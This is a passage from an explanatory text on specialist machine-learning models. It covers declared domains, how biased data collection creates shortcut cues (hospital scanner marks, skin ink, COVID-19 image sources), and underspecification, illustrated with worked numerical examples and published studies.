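The clearest successes of narrow training are outside language. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, a weather model that surpassed traditional numerical forecasting. GraphCast's comparison was with physics-based systems, however, not a general AI model.

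### The case for a declared domain

A specialist may be worth building even if it is no more skilled than a general model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base much of their case on *specification*, which means stating precisely what a component does well and what it can't do safely. This is easier when the component has few jobs.

#### Testing

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give SHA-256, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, as an example of a well-specified component. It does one job, so experts have been able to study it for decades, and software worldwide now relies on it. Engineers build large systems from such components because they can test each one separately.

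The SHA-256 example also shows the limits of the argument. SHA-256 has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether an output is right, but nobody can write a comparable definition of a malignant mole in terms of pixels. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning systems can't easily be specified this way. When a domain is declared, testers know where to look, but they can't list every condition within it, as the invented skin classifier shows.

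#### Unneeded abilities

A model with fewer abilities gives an attacker less to misuse. Its builders can also give it fewer permissions, since a program that only sorts images doesn't need internet access. The first benefit is small for a fine-tuned general model, because it usually keeps most of its other abilities.

*Generality*, how many kinds of task a system can do, is also only one source of risk. Two others are *autonomy*, how far it acts without a person's approval, and *intelligence*, how well it does its tasks. AlphaFold has high intelligence in one domain but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence but still be narrow. Systems that are high in all three are the hardest to control, so builders can reduce the risk by limiting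 any one of them.

A narrow system can still do great harm within its domain. A self-driving car could kill people, though it would be unlikely to take over a company. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a recommendation algorithm can threaten a democracy just by suggesting content, if enough people act on the hatred it amplifies.

#### Running cost

Small models need less computation per word, and a narrow domain may allow a smaller model. Leitão Filho and colleagues advise builders to use the smallest one that reaches the required performance.

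The cost of an answer also depends on its length. Warner and colleagues estimated the cost of running the downloadable models by assuming $2 an hour for each processor. Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper than the general model it came from, mainly because it wrote less reasoning before answering. The best downloadable general model, GLM-4.7, used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and cost more per question than the cheapest of the leading commercial models. So a specialist can save money, but builders need to compare the cost of a correct answer, including the cost of training, instead of just counting parameters.

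#### Responsibility

A clearly declared domain makes it easier to decide who is at fault when a model fails. If a skin-lesion classifier fails on the kind of photographs it was sold for, the provider bears some responsibility, but a clinic that uses it on X-rays has ignored the instructions. Fault is hard to assign in this way when a provider declares its model fit for any use. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act nevertheless places more restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. They compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye specialist.

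A declaration helps only if people read it, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that many users of ChatGPT have read its documentation. Providers can also write a declaration so narrow that it excuses most failures. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that several specialist models could be combined by having a general model direct each question to the right one, but either the general model or the specialist might then have caused a wrong answer, and someone would have to investigate which.

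### Does a narrow model know when to stop?

Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that specialists are safer because they don't give confident answers on subjects they know nothing about. They express expected harm as the sum, over all domains *d*, of

*P*(*d*) × *ε*(*d*) × *H*(*d*),

where *P*(*d*) is the chance that a question belongs to the domain, *ε*(*d*) is the model's error rate there, and *H*(*d*) is the harm an error does. A specialist that makes almost no errors in its own domain and refuses every other question has an expected harm close to zero.

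The refusal does most of the work in this argument. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 900 are inside a specialist's domain and 100 outside, and that every error does equal harm. The error rates are invented:

| Model | Errors inside the domain | Errors outside the domain | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, wrong on 3% inside and 10% outside | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Specialist that answers everything, wrong on 1% inside and 80% outside | 9 | 80 | 89 |
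| The same specialist, refusing everything outside | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The specialist is the safest of the three if it refuses and the most dangerous if it doesn't. But refusing leaves 100 people without an answer, which is acceptable only if they can get help elsewhere.

Narrow training doesn't teach a model to refuse. A language model assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across the possible next tokens, so it can continue any prompt. Leitão Filho and colleagues point out that ordinary pretraining seldom makes a refusal the most likely continuation. They say this about general models, but it applies at least as much to a specialist whose training data contain no refusals.

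Mini-Enedina's failures on history and literature were easy to recognise because it produced repetitive nonsense. Questions just outside its domain may be more dangerous. Its training covered shafts but not flat plates, and an engineer might describe the two in much the same words, so the model could answer a question about a plate with a complete, well-formatted calculation based on the wrong equations. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of their domain is fuzzy and that they have no formal rule for deciding whether a question falls inside it. Builders who want a specialist model to decline questions outside its domain have to add that ability separately and test it on questions close to the boundary.

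## How biased data collection narrows a model

Mini-Enedina's builders chose to train it only on shafts, so it does not cover flat plates. Many teams leave things out of their data unintentionally because they use whatever examples they can get. A hospital archive contains records only of patients who came to that hospital, and an image search returns only pictures that people have posted and tagged. A model trained on such data can have a smaller effective domain than its builders intended, even if the training goes as planned.

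### What selection does to the learned rule

Imagine every case in the intended domain, each with an input *x* and a correct label *y*. Let *S* be 1 if a case ended up in the dataset and 0 if it didn't. The builders want a model of *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input. But training uses only the collected cases, so with enough data the model approaches *p*(*y* | *x*, *S* = 1) instead. If the label is either "ill" or "well", Bayes' rule connects the two:

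odds of illness in the dataset = odds of illness in the domain × *r*(*x*),

where *r*(*x*) = *p*(*S* = 1 | *x*, ill) / *p*(*S* = 1 | *x*, well).

The odds of illness are the chance that a patient is ill divided by the chance that the patient is well. The factor *r*(*x*) is how many times more likely an ill patient was to enter the dataset than a well patient with the same kind of X-ray. If *r*(*x*) is 1 for every input, the dataset gives the right rule wherever it has examples, even if it has far too many of some kinds of patient and too few of others.

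Biased collection can narrow a model by three routes:

- Parts of the domain are missing. If the dataset has no examples of some kind of input, the model can only extrapolate from other inputs. It may fail on those cells, and the held-out test won't reveal it.
- A spurious cue is correlated with the label. If *r*(*x*) depends on some feature, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves, that feature predicts the label better or worse in the dataset than in the domain. The model can then fail wherever the cue is absent or misleading, even on kinds of patient that the dataset covers well.
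- Labels or measurements differ by site. The dataset then contains each site's own version of *x* and *y*, and the model may be reliable only at sites with the same standards and equipment.

### Missing parts of the domain

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They first examined IJB-A and Adience, two collections of faces that researchers used to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A and 7.4 per cent of Adience.

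They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of it. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of these women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. As with the invented skin classifier, an overall score on a collection like IJB-A or Adience would barely show such a gap.

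Buolamwini and Gebru measured the programs' errors and the make-up of public test collections but did not examine the companies' training data, so their results don't prove that faces missing from that data caused the errors. They also point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin and can leave darker faces badly exposed, so poor photographs may explain some of the errors.

Coverage can also vary with country and income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, on photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of everyday household objects. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and people judged whether any was right.

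Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for photographs from homes earning under $50 a month than for those from homes earning over $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems gave "food" as their first guess for a photograph of soap in Nepal.

DeVries and colleagues found a likely cause in three popular public image collections, ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages. They used location data from the photo-sharing site Flickr to map where the images came from, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. People who build image collections also tend to start with a list of English words and search the web for each one. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. A collection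 can therefore contain thousands of pictures of weddings or spices but omit the kinds most people know.

Some errors in the study have causes other than missing images. Some objects appeared in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom, which is a problem for a system that relies on the background. Some of Dollar Street's labels also describe what an object is for, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps things cool. A system that answers "pot" may be marked wrong even though the answer is reasonable. All the judges lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues think this made little difference.

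Later work has added detail to Dollar Street so that researchers can separate these causes. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of its images with typical pictures of the same object and recorded differences in pose, size, style and anything that blocked the view. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds descriptions of what each of the collection's 270 topics is for, and people in seven countries checked these descriptions. By then the collection had 38,479 images from 63 countries, but the number per country ranged from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India. Even a collection that aims for variety can have too few images from one country to show how well a system works there.

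### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

When part of a domain is missing from the training data, the model has too little information about that part. A spurious cue gives the model extra information that is useful only in that dataset.

Suppose a team building a pneumonia detector collects 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from each of two hospitals. Of these, 450 of Hospital A's images and 50 of Hospital B's show patients with pneumonia. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own small mark on every image. In the intended domain, half the patients are ill and the mark is unrelated to illness. In the formula above, the odds of illness in the domain are then 1, and *r*(*x*) is 9 for images with A's mark and 1/9 for images with B's.

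A rule that answers "ill" for A's mark and "well" for B's is right 90 per cent of the time on this dataset. The images also contain a real sign of disease in the lungs, which gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The sign is independent of the mark given the diagnosis, meaning that among ill patients it is equally common at both hospitals, and likewise among well patients. On average, the 1,000 images divide up like this:

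| Mark | Lung sign | Ill | Well | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 382.5 | 7.5 | Ill |
| A | Absent | 67.5 | 42.5 | Ill |
| B | Present | 42.5 | 67.5 | Well |
| B | Absent | 7.5 | 382.5 | Well |

The most accurate prediction always follows the mark. A's mark gives odds of 450 to 50, or 9 to 1, in favour of illness. The lung sign gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. When the mark points to illness and the lung sign doesn't, the combined odds are 9 divided by 5.7, or about 1.6 to 1, so illness is still more likely. A model that follows the mark gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, while one that follows the lung sign gets only 850.

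A third hospital then buys the same scanner as A. All its images carry A's mark, and half its patients are ill. The model that relies on the mark classifies every patient as ill, so it is right for only 50 per cent of them. A model that relied on the lung sign would still be right for 85 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a *structural failure*, meaning that the rule with the best held-out score is wrong for the intended domain. Retraining or using a better algorithm wouldn't help, because any model that does as well as possible on this dataset has to follow the mark. If the lung sign were also right 90 per cent of the time, the two rules would tie and the data would no longer determine which one the model learned. The next section covers this case.

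How bad the failure looks depends on the measure. A model that outputs probabilities would put the odds of illness at 51 for the third hospital's patients with the lung sign and 1.6 for those without it. Both are above 1, so every patient is classified as ill, but the model still ranks patients with the sign above those without it. Its AUC would fall from 0.96 on the original mixture to 0.85, a much smaller drop than in accuracy. Someone who knew about the problem could recover the 85 per cent accuracy by raising the cut-off for "ill".

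### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real case much like this one. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels gave pneumonia rates of 1.2 per cent at NIH, 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. They trained the same kind of image network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and measured its AUC on new patients:

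| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test, but on each hospital's patients separately it did about as well as the network trained only there. Pooling the data had therefore hardly improved its ability to tell ill patients from well ones within a hospital, and most of the gain came from identifying which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test.

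The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Hiding the token would still have left other clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

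To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
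| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the rates, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. The balanced network scored lowest there and highest in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that the imbalance made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the balanced network's (0.645 to 0.819). If the decline is real, the imbalance did more harm than in the invented example, where the model still ranked patients by the lung sign just as well. The networks may have learned less about lungs because the hospital was such a good predictor.

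A team that uses only one hospital's data can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, 41.1 per cent of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8 per cent of those from the emergency department. A network could identify perfectly which of the two departments each test image came from. The researchers later found that the departments used different makes of scanner, and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

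### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly, as if the mark in the two-hospital example were right 100 per cent of the time.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive images, mainly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. A second dataset, with all images from the Valencia area, was meant to be safer. Networks trained on it also did well on their own held-out images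 and poorly on the first dataset. Its positives still came from several hospitals and its negatives from one, and the two groups were collected at different times.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations for the drop in performance at a new hospital, because the drop alone doesn't prove that a model relied on a cue. Simpler networks had just as large a drop. The researchers also considered whether the labels meant different things, because images in publications are more likely to show visible disease than images from everyone with a positive laboratory test. When they counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

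They then swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources tended to be in different positions.

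The networks also used some real signs of disease. Maps of the most influential parts of the images sometimes highlighted the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs accounted for less than half of the networks' performance. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from cues that the two datasets shared, such as the patient's position. So a good score at one new hospital isn't enough to show that a model has learned to recognise the disease.

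The problem differs between COVID-19 collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test for one possible cue at a time. These tests showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from one of these three. Although sharpness and contrast did not predict the label within that collection, its images could still differ from negatives that someone else adds to them.

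### Ink around moles

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cue. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, avoided this problem by photographing the same 130 skin lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

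| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58, and cropping reduced them to three. Since the lesions were the same, the ink is by far the most likely cause of the increase. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, which suggests that something around the lesions other than the ink was also causing false alarms.

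Winkler and colleagues suggest, but didn't show, that the classifier had learned from a collection in which more melanomas than harmless moles carried ink. If so, the failure comes from the data. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor who marks a lesion may know things the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. The ink then contains information about the diagnosis that examining the lesion couldn't supply, and a model would have to use it to get the best possible held-out score. But a classifier meant to help doctors decide which lesions to worry about can't depend on marks they make after deciding.

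### When sites label or measure differently

A dataset can cover every kind of patient and still narrow a model if the sites use different criteria for the same label. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 ambiguous X-rays, all medically alike. One labels an X-ray "ill" whenever a radiologist mentions pneumonia as a possibility, which gives 60 "ill" labels. The other waits for confirmation, which gives 20. A model that can't identify the hospital does best by always answering "well", which matches 120 of the 200 labels. A model that can identify it does best by answering "ill" for the first hospital and "well" for the second, which matches 140. The difference in labelling makes the hospital a useful cue, even though the patients are equally ill at both.

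This may have happened in Zech and colleagues' data. The program that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive if a radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Mount Sinai also had many patients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. The researchers think both factors could have contributed to the 34.2 per cent rate, but their data don't show how much came from each.

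In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, four networks sorted children's X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. They did well on a public collection from a hospital in Guangzhou. On images from a hospital in Hainan, which used a different procedure to settle the diagnosis, the F1 score fell by up to 0.19 on average across the classes and by up to 0.32 for viral pneumonia. The patients and scanners also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone.

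Different labels also make the effective domain harder to measure. A model's score can fall at a new hospital because its answers are worse there, or because the hospital labels cases differently. Relabelling the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the Spanish ones, is one way to check which has happened.

A related problem arises in measurement, because scanners and software process an image before anyone adds it to a dataset. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) point out in *Position: AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components* that many processing steps are irreversible. Heavy noise reduction, for example, can turn records of two different physical states into the same data, and no later training can recover the difference. Because equipment differs between sites, the same procedure may also remove a distinction at one site and preserve it at another.

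Processing can also make a spurious cue relatively stronger. Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, the size their network accepted, and say this can remove useful medical detail and make a network rely more on other features. If shrinking the images in the two-hospital example reduced the lung sign's accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent, its odds would fall from 5.7 to 3. The scanner mark's odds would still be 9, so it would outweigh the lung sign by more than before.

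### Recognising which dataset an image came from

Networks can identify the source of ordinary photographs, not only of X-rays. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a model must identify which collection a single image came from. They found that models could do this well, and that a model trained on one collection often did poorly on others. Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly to try to reduce such bias.

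Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on six of these collections: ImageNet, a set of Flickr photographs, and four sets that paired images with text from the web, the kind of data used to train vision-language models. They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each.

The network identified which of three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from 84.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. With all six collections, it was right 69.2 per cent of the time, against about 17 per cent for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent on the first three.

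Liu and He checked that the network wasn't just memorising images. When they divided a single collection at random into several pretend collections, the network couldn't learn to tell which one a new image came from. With the real collections, more training images made it better at this task. Its internal features were also somewhat useful for recognising objects, which suggests that the differences between the collections involved what the pictures showed.

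Accuracy was above 80 per cent for 16 of the 20 possible sets of three collections. The four exceptions all included both DataComp and LAION, which take their images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The source therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the collections also differ in how their builders filtered them. LAION's builders, for instance, designed it to reproduce the performance of CLIP, an early vision-language model.

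If a network can tell two image collections apart, they can't both be representative samples of the same visual world. But neither will necessarily produce a model with a serious accidental limit, because the network may be detecting a difference in image compression that is unrelated to any label. A dataset's origin becomes a spurious cue only if it also predicts the label, as it did in the pneumonia and COVID-19 data. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) criticises researchers who treat high accuracy at telling datasets apart as direct evidence of bias in what the images show. This criticism matters more now that the test has spread to other fields, including brain scans, driving and text.

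### Does more data cure the bias?

More data from the same source gives a more precise estimate of *p*(*y* | *x*, *S* = 1), but doesn't bring it any closer to *p*(*y* | *x*). If the team in the two-hospital example collected a million X-rays in the same way, the odds would still be 9 for the mark and 5.7 for the lung sign. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that making a dataset many times larger doesn't remove its spurious cues. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so most of the photographs added to a collection of cow pictures will also show grass.

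Collecting more data from a biased source can help a model learn about groups that are rare in it. If 3 per cent of an archive's photographs show dark skin, a sample of 1,000 contains about 30 of them and a sample of 100,000 contains about 3,000. That may be enough for a model to learn from, even though the share hasn't changed. More data from the archive won't help with a group that it lacks completely.

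A small amount of the right data can help more than a large amount of data like what the team already has. Suppose the team adds 100 X-rays of well patients from hospital A and 100 of ill patients from hospital B. Hospital A now has 450 ill patients and 150 well ones, so the odds for its mark fall to 3. This is below the lung sign's 5.7, so the best rule now follows the lung sign. The model's accuracy at the third hospital rises from 50 to 85 per cent. But its held-out score falls from 90 to 85 per cent, so a team that looked only at that score would think the new data had made the model worse.

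Data from additional hospitals may help, but the evidence in these studies is limited. In Zech and colleagues' main experiment, the AUC in Indiana was 0.725 after training on NIH, 0.756 after training on Mount Sinai and 0.815 after training on both. The confidence intervals overlap, and the network trained on both also had more images to learn from. Pooling the two hospitals also let the network use the difference between them to predict illness, which inflated its score on the mixed test.

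An additional source is therefore most useful if it includes both ill and healthy patients, in similar proportions to the other sources. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study collect both positive and negative images. Janizek also says that better data had a large effect on their models' performance, while changes to the network's design had little. Similarly, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, adding more data doesn't necessarily reduce shortcuts, but collecting less biased and more accurately labelled data can.

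Adding data sources can make inconsistent labels a bigger problem. Each new hospital may have its own standard for recording pneumonia, and the more standards there are, the more a model can improve its held-out score by identifying which hospital an image came from.

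## Underspecification: when the data leave the choice of model open

In the two-hospital example, the scanner mark predicted illness better than the lung sign did, so the data favoured the wrong rule. Suppose the lung sign gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time instead of 85, which makes it exactly as accurate as the mark. The 1,000 images then divide up like this, on average:

| Mark | Lung sign | Ill | Well | Best answer |
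|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 405 | 5 | Ill |
| A | Absent | 45 | 45 | Either |
| B | Present | 45 | 45 | Either |
| B | Absent | 5 | 405 | Well |

When the two cues agree, following them gives the right answer for 810 of 820 images. When they conflict, any answer is right for half of the 180 images. A model can therefore treat the conflicting images however it likes and still get 900 of the 1,000 right. Four simple rules do this, but they score very differently at new hospitals where half the patients are ill and every image carries the same mark (accuracy in per cent):

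| Rule for answering "ill" | Held-out test | New hospital with A's scanner | New hospital with B's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mark is present | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| The lung sign is present | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Either one is present | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Both are present | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Mixtures of these rules get the same score on the held-out test. A model that follows the mark in a random half of the conflicts scores 90 per cent there and 70 per cent at either new hospital.

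### The definition

A *pipeline* is the full procedure that builders follow to train and validate a model. It chooses a model *f* from some class *F*, such as all the networks of a given design, mainly by trying to lower the *risk* on the training distribution *P*:

*R*(*f*) = average over *P* of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*).

The loss ℓ measures how bad the output *f*(*x*) is when the right label is *y*. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, which a held-out test estimates.

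D'Amour and colleagues write *F*\* for the *near-optimal set*, all the models the pipeline could return whose risk is close to the lowest possible. A pipeline is *underspecified* if *F*\* contains many different models. The pipeline checks only the held-out score, which doesn't distinguish between these models. In the hospital example, *F*\* includes all four rules in the table.

A large *F*\* isn't always a problem. For example, renumbering a network's hidden neurons changes its list of parameters but none of its answers. It becomes a problem when members of *F*\* behave differently on inputs that matter in use, because the builders may get a bad model when a good one was available. D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that which model the builders get can depend on the random numbers that start the training, the order of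 the examples or even the hardware. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements builders have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

### How it differs from structural failure

With the lung sign at 85 per cent, the failure was structural, so training the model ten times would have produced much the same defect each time. With the sign at 90 per cent, ten training runs could produce models that have equal held-out scores but differ in accuracy at the next hospital.

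The distinction affects what the builders should do. To fix a structural failure, they have to change the data or the pipeline's objective. An underspecified pipeline can already return a good model, so the builders need some way to pick it out.

The difference between the two can be small, though. If the lung sign were right 89.9 per cent of the time, the rules would be nearly tied, and a team with a few thousand images couldn't tell which was better. A team with a vast number of images would find that the mark was more accurate, so more data would resolve the underspecification in favour of the wrong rule.

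The choice of loss matters too. Suppose the builders train the model to give a probability of illness and score it on how well that matches the labels. The four rules then score worse than the best model, which gives about 99 per cent when both cues point to illness and 50 per cent when they conflict. This removes the tie but introduces a structural failure, because the best model still relies partly on the mark. At the new hospital with A's scanner, it would give a 50 per cent chance of illness to patients without the lung sign, only 10 per cent of whom are ill.

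### An epidemic in its early weeks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with three models simple enough to analyse. One of them forecasts an epidemic by dividing a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*):

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

Here β is the number of people that one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The researchers generated an epidemic from these same equations, so the model had exactly the right form. They then fitted β and *D* to the number of infections early in the outbreak.

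Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) × *I*.

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β or *D* separately. A disease that spreads slowly from people who stay infectious for a long time can produce the same early curve as one that spreads fast from people who recover quickly.

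The later course of the epidemic depends on the product β*D*, the number of people each case infects at the start. Infections peak when each case infects only one other person, which happens when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/(β*D*). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*)) / (β*D*).

Two invented fits show how much this can vary:

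| | β = 0.3, *D* = 10 | β = 0.7, *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| People infected by each early case | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

If the same share of patients needed a bed, a health service would need more than six times as many beds for one of these epidemics as for the other. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the forecast depended on which values of β and *D* the fitting procedure happened to start from.

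This tie is only approximate, unlike the one between the hospital rules. The growth rate at any moment is β*S*/*N* − 1/*D*. When 0.1 per cent of people have caught the disease, the two fits give growth rates of 0.1997 and 0.1993, which no real case count could distinguish. When 10 per cent have caught it, the rates are 0.17 and 0.13. Case counts can therefore eventually show which fit was right, but by then much of the time for planning has gone. Doctors could find out sooner by following some patients. If those patients stay infectious for about ten days, then β must be about 0.3.

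### Random features

The epidemic model has only two unknown numbers. The next example is closer to a modern neural network, which has far more parameters than it needs to fit its data. A *random-features* model is a network with one hidden layer. Its builders draw that layer's parameters at random and train only the weights that combine the layer's outputs.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed large networks of this kind that differed only in the random draw. The networks all had practically the same risk on the training distribution. But for any one of them, the researchers could construct a small shift in the average input that roughly tripled its risk, while the risk of a network with a different draw rose less.

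In a simplified example, each input consists of 100 independent numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the right answer depends only on the first, *x*₁. Model A gives the right answer plus an error of 0.1 × *x*₂, and model B gives the right answer plus an error of 0.1 × *x*₃. Each has an average squared error of 0.01. If the mean of *x*₂ rises to 1.41 and its variance stays at 1, the average of *x*₂² rises from 1 to 3, so model A's average squared error rises to 0.03, while model B's stays at 0.01.

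The risk determines the average size of a model's errors but not which direction of shift in the input makes them worse. An input with many variables can shift in many directions, and two models with the same risk can be vulnerable to shifts in different ones. The shift can also be hard to notice because it is small relative to the input. In this example, the shift has a length of 1.41, while a typical input has a length of about 10, counting all 100 numbers.

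The result shows that a damaging shift exists for each network, but not that one is likely to occur. Someone has to choose the shift to suit a particular network, whereas new hospitals choose their scanners without regard to the network.

### Genetic risk scores

The last of the three models is a *polygenic risk score* built from real data. Such a score predicts a trait from many variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. It is usually a weighted sum, with one weight per variant. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that affects the trait may have dozens of neighbours that predict the trait almost as well without affecting it. Builders usually group variants that are often inherited together and keep one from each group.

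Within the population that supplied the data, it hardly matters which variant a score uses. It can matter in other populations, because they have different histories and variants that occur together in one may not in another. Suppose a harmless variant accompanies the causal one in 99 per cent of people in one population and 70 per cent in another. A score that uses the harmless variant would do well in the first population and much worse in the second.

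D'Amour and colleagues tested this with the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health records. They used data from mostly British people to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each based on a different choice of genetic variants from the same clusters. The predictors performed about equally well on new British data, but their performance varied much more on data from people classed as non-British.

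The rank correlation between the two sets of test results was 0.135, where 1 means both tests ranked the predictors in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. A predictor's British score therefore gave almost no indication of how well it ranked for other patients. The usual method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the rest.

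These results are for one trait, and "non-British" covers people with very different ancestries. Still, the models are plain weighted sums, so underspecification doesn't require a neural network. Some of the predictors also transferred fairly well, so *F*\* contained a usable model, but the held-out test couldn't distinguish it from the others.

### The Rashomon effect

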